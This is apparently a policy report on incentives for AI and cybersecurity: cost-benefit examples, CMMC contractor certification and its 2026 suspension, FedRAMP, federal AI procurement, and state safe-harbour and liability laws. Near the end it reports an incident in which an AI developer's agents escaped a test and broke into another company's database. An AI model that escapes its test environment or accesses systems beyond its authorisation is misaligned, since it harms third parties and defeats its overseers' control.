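The ceiling depends on the shape of S. In both of the original families, spending has smoothly diminishing returns. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an article on the model, credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the result to many other functions, but Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a case in which a firm should spend up to 50%. The model also assumes that the firm cares only about average losses, that spending makes a breach less likely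 but no less damaging, and that attackers do not change their methods in response. The last assumption is doubtful for AI systems, given NIST's finding that security tests overrate AI models when the attacker adapts. The original version counts only the firm's own losses, although Gordon and colleagues later added losses to others.

An example shows how much losses outside the company can matter. Suppose a breach of a company's AI system would cause $20 million in damage, and the company would bear 40% of it. A security control costs $500,000 a year and cuts the yearly probability of a breach from 10% to 6%.

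| | Everyone's losses | The company's own losses |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one breach | $20,000,000 | $8,000,000 |
| Expected yearly loss without the control | $2,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with the control | $1,200,000 | $480,000 |
| Yearly saving | $800,000 | $320,000 |
| Cost of the control | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Net result | $300,000 gain | $180,000 loss |

The control is worth its cost to society, but the company declines it because it would cost the company more than it saves the company. To change that decision, a government has to close a gap of $180,000 a year. It could pay the company that amount, help bring the price of the control down to $320,000, or make the company responsible for more of the damage. The control would pay for itself if the company bore 62.5% of the losses.

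The Gordon-Loeb ceiling leads to a similar answer. For the company's own expected loss of $800,000, the ceiling is about $294,000, so under the model's assumptions the company would never choose to spend $500,000. For everyone's losses, the ceiling is about $736,000. But real controls often can't be bought in part. If this one removed the risk entirely for $500,000, it would save the company $800,000, so the company would buy it even though the price is well above $294,000.

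In practice no government knows these numbers. If the control cut the risk only to 8%, it would save society $400,000, which is less than the control costs, and a subsidy would be wasted. Subsidies would also go to some companies that would have bought the control anyway. A company that bore 70% of the losses would save $560,000, enough to justify buying it without a subsidy. For a small firm whose breach would do $2 million of damage, the same cut in risk would save society only $80,000. If the control costs that firm $100,000, the firm should not buy it, and it would make more sense for the supplier to build the protection into the product.

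### The incentives the US considered in 2013

President Obama's Executive Order 13636 of February 2013 commissioned the Cybersecurity Framework and made participation voluntary. The White House gave the departments of Homeland Security, the Treasury and Commerce 120 days to recommend incentives to participate, each in its own report. According to Commerce's notice in the Federal Register (2013), the department also had to say which incentives would need new legislation.

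DHS published its *Incentives Study Analytic Report* (2013) with a shorter summary that stressed developing markets such as cyber insurance. The Treasury Department set out a method for judging incentives and then briefly assessed seven options. In August 2013 the administration published eight areas that the recommendations covered, which National Law Review described. The last column of this table matches each area to the problems discussed above.

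| Incentive | What it would involve | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber insurance | Insurers take the framework into account when they set terms | Outsiders cannot see a firm's security |
| Grants | Participation counts towards federal grants | Losses fall on others; fixed costs |
| Process preference | Participants get some government services sooner | Losses fall on others |
| Liability limits | Participants face smaller or fewer claims after a breach | Losses fall on others, but only as a reward for adoption |
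| Streamlined regulation | Agencies remove overlapping security rules | Fixed costs |
| Public recognition | The government names participants | Buyers cannot see security |
| Rate recovery | Regulated utilities may pass security costs on to customers | Losses fall on others, who then share the cost |
| Research | The government funds tools that the market does not supply | Fixed costs |

Insurance is an attractive way to promote security standards because insurers have their own money at stake and so have a reason to check a policyholder's security. There are signs of this in Britain, where one charity told Ipsos that cover would be prohibitively expensive without Cyber Essentials. Another had never found the scheme very useful but was considering the stricter version because insurers increasingly ask for it. However, only 10% of British businesses have a specific cyber policy. Insurers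 also price only the losses they have to pay for, so harm to outsiders affects the premium only if they can claim against the policyholder.

Limits on liability reduce the share of the damage that a company bears, which was already too small, so they can work only if the company has to earn them. In the example above, the control becomes worthwhile if adopting it cuts the company's share of losses from 40% to 25%. If the government gave every company the lower share whether or not it adopted the control, the control would save this company only $200,000 and the gap would grow to $300,000.

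None of the eight deals directly with security that depends on other firms. A large customer can address this by requiring its suppliers to meet a standard. In the breaches survey, 41% of large British businesses required some suppliers to hold a security certificate, up from 21% a year earlier. The 2013 order dealt with the American government's own contracts separately, by having the Department of Defense and the General Services Administration advise whether those contracts should include security standards.

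## How do governments use their purchasing power?

A government can refuse to buy from companies that do not meet a security standard. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the US government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year. The most ambitious attempt to use that money for security is the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether suppliers protect sensitive information. By August 2026, about 2,000 of the roughly 80,000 suppliers that would need the scheme's main certificate had it, and the Pentagon had stopped asking for it in new contracts.

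### From a standard to a contract clause

CMMC checks compliance with a standard that was already in force, NIST's SP 800-171. The standard has 110 requirements for protecting "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which a law or government policy restricts. It reaches a supplier in six steps:

1. The Pentagon adopts the standard for companies that hold this kind of information.
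2. A clause in each contract obliges the supplier to meet it. Defence contracts have done this since 2017.
3. For each new contract, the office that needs the work picks a CMMC level to match the sensitivity of the information, and the call for bids states that level.
4. The bidder assesses itself or hires an outside assessor. It must have the required status by the time the Pentagon awards the contract, and it must affirm every year that it still complies.
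5. The supplier passes the duty on to subcontractors that will handle the information, and checks that they are ready, as Akin Gump's *DoD Begins Phased Implementation of CMMC Final Rule* advises.
6. If a company knowingly lies about its compliance, the government can sue it under the False Claims Act for up to three times the loss, plus penalties. An employee who reports the lie can receive a share of the money.

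GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the three levels as the Pentagon designed them:

| Level | Information the supplier handles | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an outside assessor, every three years |
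| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 110 plus 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

Under the final contract rule in the Federal Register (2025), an assessment status is "current" only if compliance has not changed since the assessment, so a company cannot pass once and then let its compliance lapse for three years.

### Why the Pentagon lost faith in self-attestation

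Suppliers originally only had to state that they met the standard. Schoemaker recounts that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found they lacked many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. Nine companies are too few to show how common the problem was, but the Pentagon set up CMMC the following year.

A company's own score can be badly wrong, as a later case shows. Suppliers start with 110 points and lose one, three or five for each requirement they have not met, down to a minimum of −203. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the official record until June 2023. In March 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

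Honest companies also make mistakes when they assess their own security. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit organisation that accredits CMMC's outside assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements and admits that its own self-assessments lacked rigour. IT staff who assess their own network are judging their own work, and their managers may treat every gap they report as a failure. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessment, so its claim that there is "absolutely no substitute" for it deserves some suspicion, but its account of its own mistakes is more convincing.

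*Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a similar gap between confidence and proof in two industry surveys. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind the surveys, sell products and services to contractors that need to comply with CMMC.

Outside assessment has its own weakness, because the supplier chooses and pays the assessor. Somebody also has to check the assessors. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third Party Organizations* recommended that The Cyber AB examine employment records to confirm that assessment firms employed the certified staff they listed. The inspector general also wanted firms without a certified quality control lead to lose their authorisation until they could show they had one.

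### What an assessment costs

The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) said in a news release that compliance could cost a small firm up to $593,800. Other official estimates are far lower, mainly because they cover only the assessment.

| Estimate | Lower figure | Higher figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon plan of 2021, reported by GAO | $4,042 | $117,768 | One assessment; the range spans all types |
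| Draft CMMC rule, reported by Schoemaker | $14,300 (self-assessment) | $37,000 (outside assessment) | Assessment costs per year |
| SBA | $388,600 (self-assessment) | $593,800 (outside assessment) | All the costs of complying, per certification |

Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026) separates the cost of putting security controls in place from the cost of verifying them. Contractors have been required to have the controls since 2017, and CMMC added the verification. Part of the $593,800 bill that one firm complained about may therefore have been for work it should already have done.

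The SBA's own figures support this reading. A firm that only has to assess itself still pays $388,600, or about 65% of the larger total. The remaining $205,200 is well above the Pentagon's highest estimate for an assessment, and preparation may account for some of the difference. The Cyber AB, for example, paid for a practice assessment before its real one.

### The suspension of July 2026

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC over three years from November 2025, and to make outside assessments a general requirement for Level 2 in November 2026. Assessment capacity was already a problem. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, about 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification. At one assessment every three years, they would need almost 27,000 assessments a year, or about 240 for each of the 110 or so authorised firms. Those firms had issued about 2,000 certificates since early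 2025, or roughly a dozen per firm per year.

Demand would have grown once contracts required the certificate, and The Cyber AB expected enough assessors by the end of 2028. But GAO found in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not documented what it would do if there were too few assessors. Officials said they could grant waivers, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

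On 13 July the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase II of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* explains that new contracts can now require only self-assessments, while the 110 requirements and subcontractors' duties remain. Government assessors still inspect selected companies. Some existing contracts will also change, at the next modification or before the next option period, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

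So the Pentagon has gone back, at least for now, to the method it had judged inadequate, though in a somewhat stricter form. BDO, which sells CMMC advice, notes that a company must mark each requirement as met or not met, and that the system rejects any Level 2 score below 88. The government keeps these entries for six years, which deters deliberate fraud because they would help a prosecutor prove that a company had lied, but does less to catch honest mistakes.

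A task force had until mid-September to recommend reforms (McGuireWoods, *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review*, 2026). By late October it had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but the suspension of CMMC Phase II requirements continued. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed any loosening of the standard. In December a Florida assessment firm sued, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

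### Small suppliers and paperwork

The SBA says CMMC drove many small firms to leave defence work or consider leaving, but it does not say how many left. It also says the next phase would have affected more than 120,000 small businesses. Only 80,000 contractors of all sizes need Level 2 certification, so the SBA's number probably includes firms that could have assessed themselves.

The complaint is plausible even without a count. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, and a company must have its certificate by the time the Pentagon awards the contract, so a newcomer pays for certification before it knows whether it will earn anything. An established contractor may be able to charge some of the cost back to the government.

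The Cyber AB replies that about 80% of the authorised assessment firms are small businesses and have met the same requirements. But these firms specialise in security and wanted to sell CMMC assessments, so their success is weak evidence that a machine shop with 20 employees could do the same.

Some of these companies get free help. GAO lists Project Spectrum, a Pentagon training and advice programme that had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025, and NSA services with about 1,600 participants. The Pentagon's mentoring scheme for inexperienced suppliers has only 65 pairs. Industry representatives told GAO that such resources were generally helpful, but nobody seems to have measured whether they improved security.

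Governments also use grants to promote security where they are not the customer. In 2021, the US Congress set aside $1 billion over four years for the cybersecurity of state and local governments, which had to produce security plans to get the money. Britain has funded hands-on help and security certification for small organisations in sectors such as legal aid. Such schemes suit charities and town councils that would never bid for a defence contract, but they reach only those that apply.

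The Cyber AB, which wants to keep the audits, also says that much of the documentation it had to produce took more work than its security value justified. It wrote some policies and ran some exercises solely to satisfy the assessment. When asked what had reduced its risk, it named multi-factor authentication, limits on access, monitoring of activity logs and prompt software updates.

Davies has made the argument more broadly, telling a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment records only one moment. She also complained that CMMC protects data but not the machines on a factory floor, where an attack could stop production. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that more than half of the over 1,100 responses to the Pentagon supported the pause. People who found the scheme expensive had more reason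 to respond, so the responses may not represent all suppliers.

These are good reasons to change the 110 requirements, but the suspension only stopped the outside check. Suppliers must still meet every requirement and keep the records. Shorter documentation and clearer labels on government information would help more. Harper notes that contractors and defence officials described the government's inconsistent labelling as a major problem. A supplier that cannot tell which files are sensitive may have to protect every computer it owns.

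### FedRAMP, the gateway for cloud services

Most AI products reach US agencies over the internet, so their suppliers also meet the requirements of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011. A cloud provider applies controls from NIST's main catalogue at a low, moderate or high level, and an outside assessor tests them. An agency then authorises the service, and other agencies can reuse the evidence. Reuse spreads the fixed cost of an assessment over many customers. CMMC does this less well because it assesses each supplier's own network.

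FedRAMP authorisation has a reputation for being slow and expensive. In March 2025 the programme began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with evidence that computers can collect and check. That August it gave priority to chatbots and similar AI services for federal workers.

FedRAMP also affects companies that don't sell cloud services. A defence supplier that stores sensitive information in the cloud has to use a provider with FedRAMP authorisation at the moderate level or its equivalent. The Cyber AB says suppliers have to work out for themselves whether an outside IT company counts as a cloud provider and, if so, whether its authorisation is valid. It wants the Pentagon to accept other recognised certificates where they cover the relevant controls.

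For AI security, the main limitation is what the assessor examines. NIST has not yet published its AI versions of the controls that FedRAMP relies on. An authorisation therefore gives an agency good evidence about the servers, accounts and encryption behind an AI assistant, but much less about whether a hidden instruction in an email could hijack the assistant.

### Rules for buying AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to buy AI. Its current guidance, from April 2025, has applied to new purchases since that autumn. Contracts must bar suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI products without the agency's consent, and must make it easier for the agency to switch suppliers. Agencies also have to test and monitor the systems they buy. The guidance doesn't name an AI security standard that suppliers must meet, so each agency has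 to decide how much security to require.

In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued contract terms for language models, but these concern political neutrality rather than security. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed adding a clause on safeguarding AI systems to its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The draft restricted what suppliers could do with government data and favoured American AI.

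Congress has gone further on security. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover model theft, data poisoning, tampering, insider threats and weak points in the supply chain. The Pentagon must then write it into contracts. Congress asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026 but set no deadline for finishing the work.

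A supplier has no obligations under section 1513 until the Pentagon completes the framework and changes its contract rules. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes such as CMMC where possible, which made sense when outside assessments were about to become routine. While the suspension lasts, the Pentagon cannot use CMMC to require an outside assessment in a new contract, so an AI framework attached to it would have to rely on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Outsiders would find it even harder to spot a false claim about the protection of model weights than one about passwords, because few people have experience auditing how weights are protected.

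### Does certification work? The British evidence

Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for some contracts, mainly those that involve personal data or certain IT services. For the basic certificate, a company completes a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. The stricter version adds technical tests. The basic certificate costs a small firm a few hundred pounds, yet few businesses hold one, and most never bid for the contracts that require it.

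The government cites evidence that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some or all of this difference may have existed before certification, because companies choose whether to get certified and those that do were probably more careful to begin with.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 10% chance, and the certificate changes neither chance.

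| | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are careful | 90% | 20% |
| Share that are careless | 10% | 80% |
| Claims per 100 firms per year | 1.9 | 8.2 |

In this example, certified firms make 77% fewer claims even though the certificate is useless. The real certificate surely does some good, since its controls block common attacks, but the 92% figure doesn't measure how much of the difference the certificate caused. Certified firms may also make fewer claims because small British organisations can get free cyber insurance when they certify, and a firm that forgets it has a policy will not claim on it.

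The government's 2024 evaluation relied largely on surveys and interviews. These can show whether organisations found the scheme useful, but not how many breaches they would have had without it. A better study would compare similar firms whose certification didn't depend on how cautious they were. The government could, for example, introduce a contract requirement for some types of purchase a year before others, then compare breaches between the two groups of suppliers. It could also choose by lottery which small firms get free help with certification. The Pentagon could have learned a lot by starting CMMC in this way.

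### CSET's advice on AI procurement

Schoemaker drew five recommendations for AI from the history of cybersecurity rules. The government should sort AI systems into risk categories and reserve audits for the riskier ones. It should train its buyers and use outside auditors while keeping the final decision for itself. Contracts should also require suppliers to report AI incidents.

The case for risk categories is strong. Schoemaker pointed out that the OMB guidance then in force put an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line in the same category as an AI system that steers a missile. OMB's 2025 guidance has a single "high-impact" category and doesn't distinguish further among risky systems. The Pentagon had already seen the value of being selective when it cut the number of suppliers that needed a CMMC audit from 221,286 to 78,085, though that was still far more than the assessors could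 handle.

Training matters because the people who write contracts decide which requirements go into them. A buyer who does not understand CMMC's levels may demand an audit for harmless information or fail to demand one for information that matters. CMMC officials hoped that 70% of the relevant staff, about 113,000 people, would take an introductory course within a year of the scheme's start. According to GAO, 267 had completed it by September 2025, seven months after the course opened and shortly before the scheme began.

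Schoemaker's advice to use outside auditors has held up less well. It was meant to get around the government's shortage of skilled staff, but CMMC showed that the private sector can run short too. AI security has fewer specialists and less agreement on what to test. Schoemaker also noted that the NIST AI framework would need rewriting, or a companion document with firm requirements, before the government could enforce it through contracts. A government could start with AI audits of a few dozen of its riskiest systems and find out what works before asking tens of thousands of suppliers to pay for them.

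### Leverage over the largest AI companies

Frontier AI developers do not depend on the Pentagon for most of their income, as a small defence contractor may. In 2022, US government AI contracts were worth $3.3 billion, less than half a per cent of what the government awards in a typical year. Spending has almost certainly grown since, though so have these companies' other sales. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for a nominal $1. Losing such a contract would barely reduce a company's revenue, so the threat to cancel it has less financial force.

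Companies still have a reason to want federal contracts, because having the government as a customer helps them sell to banks, hospitals and foreign governments. Schoemaker argues that companies often extend the practices they adopt for government contracts to their commercial business, and that NIST's cybersecurity framework became a worldwide "de facto standard" partly for this reason. If so, a purchasing rule can also protect people who never deal with the government.

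Companies can also keep government work separate from the rest of their business. The Cyber AB met its requirements with a special government edition of Microsoft's office software, which it calls extremely expensive. BDO advises suppliers to consider building a separate secure area for government information so that the rest of the business stays outside the rules. This is sensible for a manufacturer with a few sensitive drawings, and it keeps costs down, but other customers may get no extra protection.

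Such a separation might not protect model weights. If a developer runs the same model for the government and for the public, a thief needs only the less protected copy. A contract that secures only the government's servers would protect the government's data but leave the weights exposed elsewhere. To protect the weights, the contract would have to cover every place where the developer stores the model, including those unrelated to government work. A developer is much more likely to refuse such a demand, and an agency whose staff already rely on the model may be unwilling to give it up.

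## Should following a standard protect a company from liability?

Victims of a security failure can sue a company even if it has never sold anything to the government. Some legislatures therefore offer a safe harbour, which gives companies some protection from lawsuits or fines if they follow a named standard. A safe harbour can benefit the public if the standard is specific enough to check and most companies would otherwise have ignored it. Existing American safe harbour laws only partly meet these conditions, and none was written for attacks on AI systems.

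### What changes in court

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant leaks medical records and the patients sue for negligence. They must prove that the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed them. Without any safe harbour, courts already accept industry standards and even advisory guidelines as evidence of what reasonable care means, according to *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank. But that evidence is not conclusive. In 1932 an American appeals court found tugboat owners negligent for lacking working radios, although most of the industry did not use them. Courts have also awarded punitive damages against manufacturers that followed industry standards but knew of a remaining danger.

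A safe harbour gives compliance a fixed legal effect, which can take several forms:

- **Immunity:** the patients cannot bring the claim at all.
- **Affirmative defence:** the patients can prove their whole case and still lose, but the hospital has to prove that it followed the standard.
- **Rebuttable presumption:** the court assumes that the hospital took reasonable care unless the other side proves that it did not.
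- **Mitigation:** the hospital remains liable, but a regulator may reduce the penalty.

| Law | What the company must show | Standards that count | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | It has a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a standard, and it follows the programme | Named frameworks from NIST, ISO and others | A defence to negligence claims over data breaches |
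| US health-data law, 2021 | It had recognised practices in place for the previous 12 months | Practices developed by NIST, among others | The regulator must consider a lower penalty |
| Texas, 2025 | It discovered its own violation, for example through an internal review | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised AI framework | A defence against the state's penalties |
| Colorado, 2024 version | It discovered and cured its own violation, and otherwise followed a standard | NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | A defence against the state, since repealed |

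### Ohio's defence and its limits

Ohio's Data Protection Act is the usual model. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lets a company fit its security programme to its size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools, so a small clinic does not need the defences of a bank. When NIST or ISO publishes a final revision of its standard, the company has one year to conform, and the legislature does not need to amend the law.

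The defence covers only some failures of AI systems. It applies to breaches of personal information that create a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. A hijacked assistant that leaks customers' records could cause such a breach, but the theft of model weights or an agent's unauthorised payment would not count. None of the listed frameworks is specific to AI. A victim could argue that prompt injection is an "anticipated threat", which the programme must be designed to address, but the court would have to decide what protection is adequate.

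Proving compliance may also be hard. The Ohio State Bar Association notes that the act does not explain how a company can show that its programme "reasonably conforms". A client note from the law firm Vorys, *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, adds that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A company may therefore follow a framework for years and learn only at trial whether it has a defence.

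### Lower penalties for health companies

The U.S. Congress chose a weaker form of protection in January 2021. When the Department of Health and Human Services decides on fines, audits and other remedies under the health-privacy law HIPAA, it must consider whether the organisation had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months, so adopting them just after a breach is not enough to qualify.

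Covington's *HITECH Amendment Provides Some Protection for Covered Entities and Business Associates* (2021) describes the amendment as a chance to reduce penalties rather than a complete safe harbour. The codified text on GovInfo preserves the regulator's power to enforce its security rule and creates no liability for organisations that don't adopt the practices. The amendment keeps more of the threat of punishment than Ohio's law does. Its drawback is that it doesn't set the size of the reduction, so a hospital can't calculate how much the practices will save it.

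### Texas and Colorado

The Texas defence is narrower than most summaries suggest. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, following NIST's generative AI profile gives a company a defence only if it also discovered the violation through an internal review. A company that finds the violation through adversarial testing or a user's complaint has a defence without following any NIST document, which weakens the incentive to adopt one.

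The law also has little to do with security. It prohibits intentional discrimination, certain sexual deepfakes and AI designed to encourage suicide, among other things. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and a company first has 60 days to fix any violation that can be cured. The penalty for an incurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000. The law presumes that the defendant took reasonable care, but most of its prohibitions depend on what the company intended, so the presumption may rarely matter.

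Colorado no longer offers its defence for companies that follow AI standards. To use it under the 2024 law, a company had to discover and cure the violation as well as follow the NIST and ISO texts, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and its main duties start on 1 January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). According to FPF (2026), the new law removes the affirmative defences and a rebuttable presumption, and specifies that complying with it does not excuse a breach of any other law.

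Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defence matters less than it seems. Companies wanted a defence under the old law because it required "reasonable care" against discrimination and they could not be sure what that meant. The new law mostly requires specific notices, records and human reviews, and a company can tell whether it has done these. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI security, because nobody has yet reduced reasonable care in that field to a short list of tasks.

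### Incentives and obligations in state bills

Fryc's survey, which predates Colorado's repeal, sorts state laws and bills by how they use outside standards. Among the enacted laws, Texas's uses them as an incentive. Montana's requires deployers of AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers such standards. California's and New York's require developers to disclose how they use such standards. The pending bills fall into three groups.

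| Subject of the bills | Examples | Role of outside standards |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Illinois, Utah, Tennessee, Nebraska | Obligation to have a framework that takes them into account |
| Liability | Illinois, Maryland, Vermont | Incentive: protection from product liability claims |
| Automated decisions | Washington | Both: duties, and a presumption of compliance for those who follow NIST or ISO |
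| Automated decisions | New York | Obligation, with the attorney general able to designate further standards |

The liability bills would require more of developers than of deployers. A developer would have to test and audit its system, then send the state attorney general a data sheet on its intended uses, training data, known risks and the results of attacks by its own testers. A deployer would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards. This requirement for deployers seems too lenient for AI agents, because the deployer often decides which files and accounts an agent can reach.

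These bills also measure much of the developer's work against "industry best practices". Unless a legislature or regulator specifies which practices count, an industry could earn protection by agreeing to do very little. New York's bill is unusual in letting an official name qualifying standards.

### Who pays for the protection?

A safe harbour costs the government almost nothing, but some victims lose compensation they would have received. The invented company from the discussion of adoption shows how much this can matter. Because it bears only 40% of the $20 million damage from a breach, it declines a $500,000 control that would cut the yearly probability of a breach from 10% to 6%. The control would cost $180,000 a year more than it would save the company on average.

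Now suppose the state offers to lift half of the company's remaining expected loss of $480,000 if it adopts the control. The offer is worth $240,000 a year, which more than covers the gap. (The example assumes that at least half of the company's loss consists of legal claims, since no law can excuse it from repairing its own computers.)

| Expected yearly cost | No control | Control alone | Control and safe harbour |
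|---|---|---|---|
| Company's losses | $800,000 | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| Cost of the control | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Company's total** | $800,000 | $980,000 | $740,000 |
| **Other people's losses** | $1,200,000 | $720,000 | $960,000 |
| **Everyone's total** | $2,000,000 | $1,700,000 | $1,700,000 |

The safe harbour moves $240,000 of loss from the company to the victims. Outsiders as a group are still $240,000 better off than without the control, because fewer breaches happen. But the people whose records do leak are worse off than under the old rule, because they recover less.

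If the company would have bought the control anyway, perhaps because a large customer required it, the offer raises outsiders' expected losses from $720,000 to $960,000 and gives them nothing in return. Assuming all the companies in a state had these same losses, outsiders would gain overall only if fewer than half of the protected companies would have adopted the control without the offer.

It also matters whether compliance reduces risk. Suppose the company could qualify with $50,000 of paperwork that leaves the probability of a breach at 10%. Its expected loss would fall from $800,000 to $400,000, so it would gain $350,000 a year after paying for the paperwork, while victims would lose $400,000. A legislature that accepts a weak standard can therefore leave the public worse off than if it had done nothing.

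Even a good standard can discourage companies from going beyond it. Suppose an extra measure costs $50,000 and would cut the probability of a breach from 6% to 5%. The measure would save the company $80,000 if the company bore its usual share of the damage, but only $40,000 under the safe harbour, so the company would not buy it. Society would miss a $200,000 saving.

These figures support limited protection. In the example, relieving the company of 37.5% of its remaining loss would be just enough to make the control worthwhile, and any further relief would only benefit the company at the victims' expense. A legislature can't calculate the exact share for every company, but it can deny protection to companies that knew of a specific danger and ignored it, and require proof that the controls work.

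### Are NIST's documents precise enough?

In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, doubts that NIST's documents can define reasonable care. Choi argues that NIST's recent frameworks for cybersecurity, software development and AI avoid concrete metrics and outcomes and allow a wide range of practices, whereas an ordinary standard makes practice uniform. A court that uses such a framework to define reasonable care is largely letting each company set its own definition.

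The argument rests partly on NIST's history of setting standards. A 1965 law required NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform federal standards for data processing. In the first decade, NIST spent nearly four-fifths of its congressional funding for this work on standards and guidelines but published only 27 standards, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for counties. A new standard took three years on average, or five if an outside industry group took part. NIST issued 97 more in the following decade but has since withdrawn nearly all the standards in the series. Choi concludes that software development is too varied for one body to standardise, and that NIST's own retreat from uniform standards is the strongest evidence against mandating them.

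Other scholars are more optimistic. Choi cites William McGeveran, who finds that security experts broadly agree on the core of a company's duty to protect data. Choi also cites a study by Scott Shackelford and colleagues, which finds that state laws are converging on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and a list of controls from the Center for Internet Security. But even if laws cite the same framework, courts may not be able to apply it. Charlotte Tschider, whom Choi cites as well, warns that the flexibility of such frameworks makes it very difficult for courts to decide whether a company's security was reasonable.

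A better reply is that NIST also writes more precise documents. Ohio's list includes SP 800-171, which has 110 requirements that the Pentagon turns into a numerical score. Ohio also requires a company to comply with its own written programme, so a victim can at least compare what the company promised with what it did. The history can also be read differently, since a standard for magnetic tape may disappear simply because people stop using tape. AES, an encryption standard from the same NIST series, has been used worldwide for more than two decades.

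But AES specifies a calculation that is either right or wrong, while securing an AI agent requires judgements about what access it needs and how much testing is enough. Choi's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the AI Risk Management Framework, the document that AI laws cite most often. A safe harbour for AI security would work better if it named particular controls, such as limits on who can copy model weights, and left the rest to ordinary negligence law.

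Vagueness also makes the offer less attractive to companies. In the example, protection worth $240,000 has to cover a gap of $180,000. If the company thinks it has less than a 75% chance of convincing a court that it complied, the protection's expected value falls below $180,000 and the company will not buy the control. Legal fees would raise that threshold.

### Liability as the incentive

The opposite approach gives companies no protection and relies on the fear of lawsuits to make them improve their security. If the company in the example had to pay for all the damage, the $500,000 control would save it $800,000 a year, so it would need no reward for buying the control. The government also would not have to decide which standard deserves legal protection.

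By October 2026 the Trump administration's declared position was that AI companies should remain liable under existing law. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had refused to give them a "liability shield". Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for an incident in which the company's agents escaped a test and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October the president's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but in November it urged regulatory relief for companies that report incidents.

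It is unclear whether existing law can do what the administration expects of it. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. If an agent breaks into a server that neither its developer nor its user wanted it to enter, prosecutors may find nobody with that intent. Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor, who fears that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, yet "no one could be liable under current law".

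Victims can still sue for negligence, but few precedents establish how careful an AI developer must be. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, the main result of many cyberattacks. And both the developer and the deployer influence what an agent does, so each can blame the other. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) addresses this problem in discrimination claims by dividing fault between the developer and the deployer. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to, and a contract generally cannot shift either party's liability to the other. A similar rule for security would give both companies a reason to take care, although "intended use" is harder to define for an agent that people buy to do almost anything on a computer.

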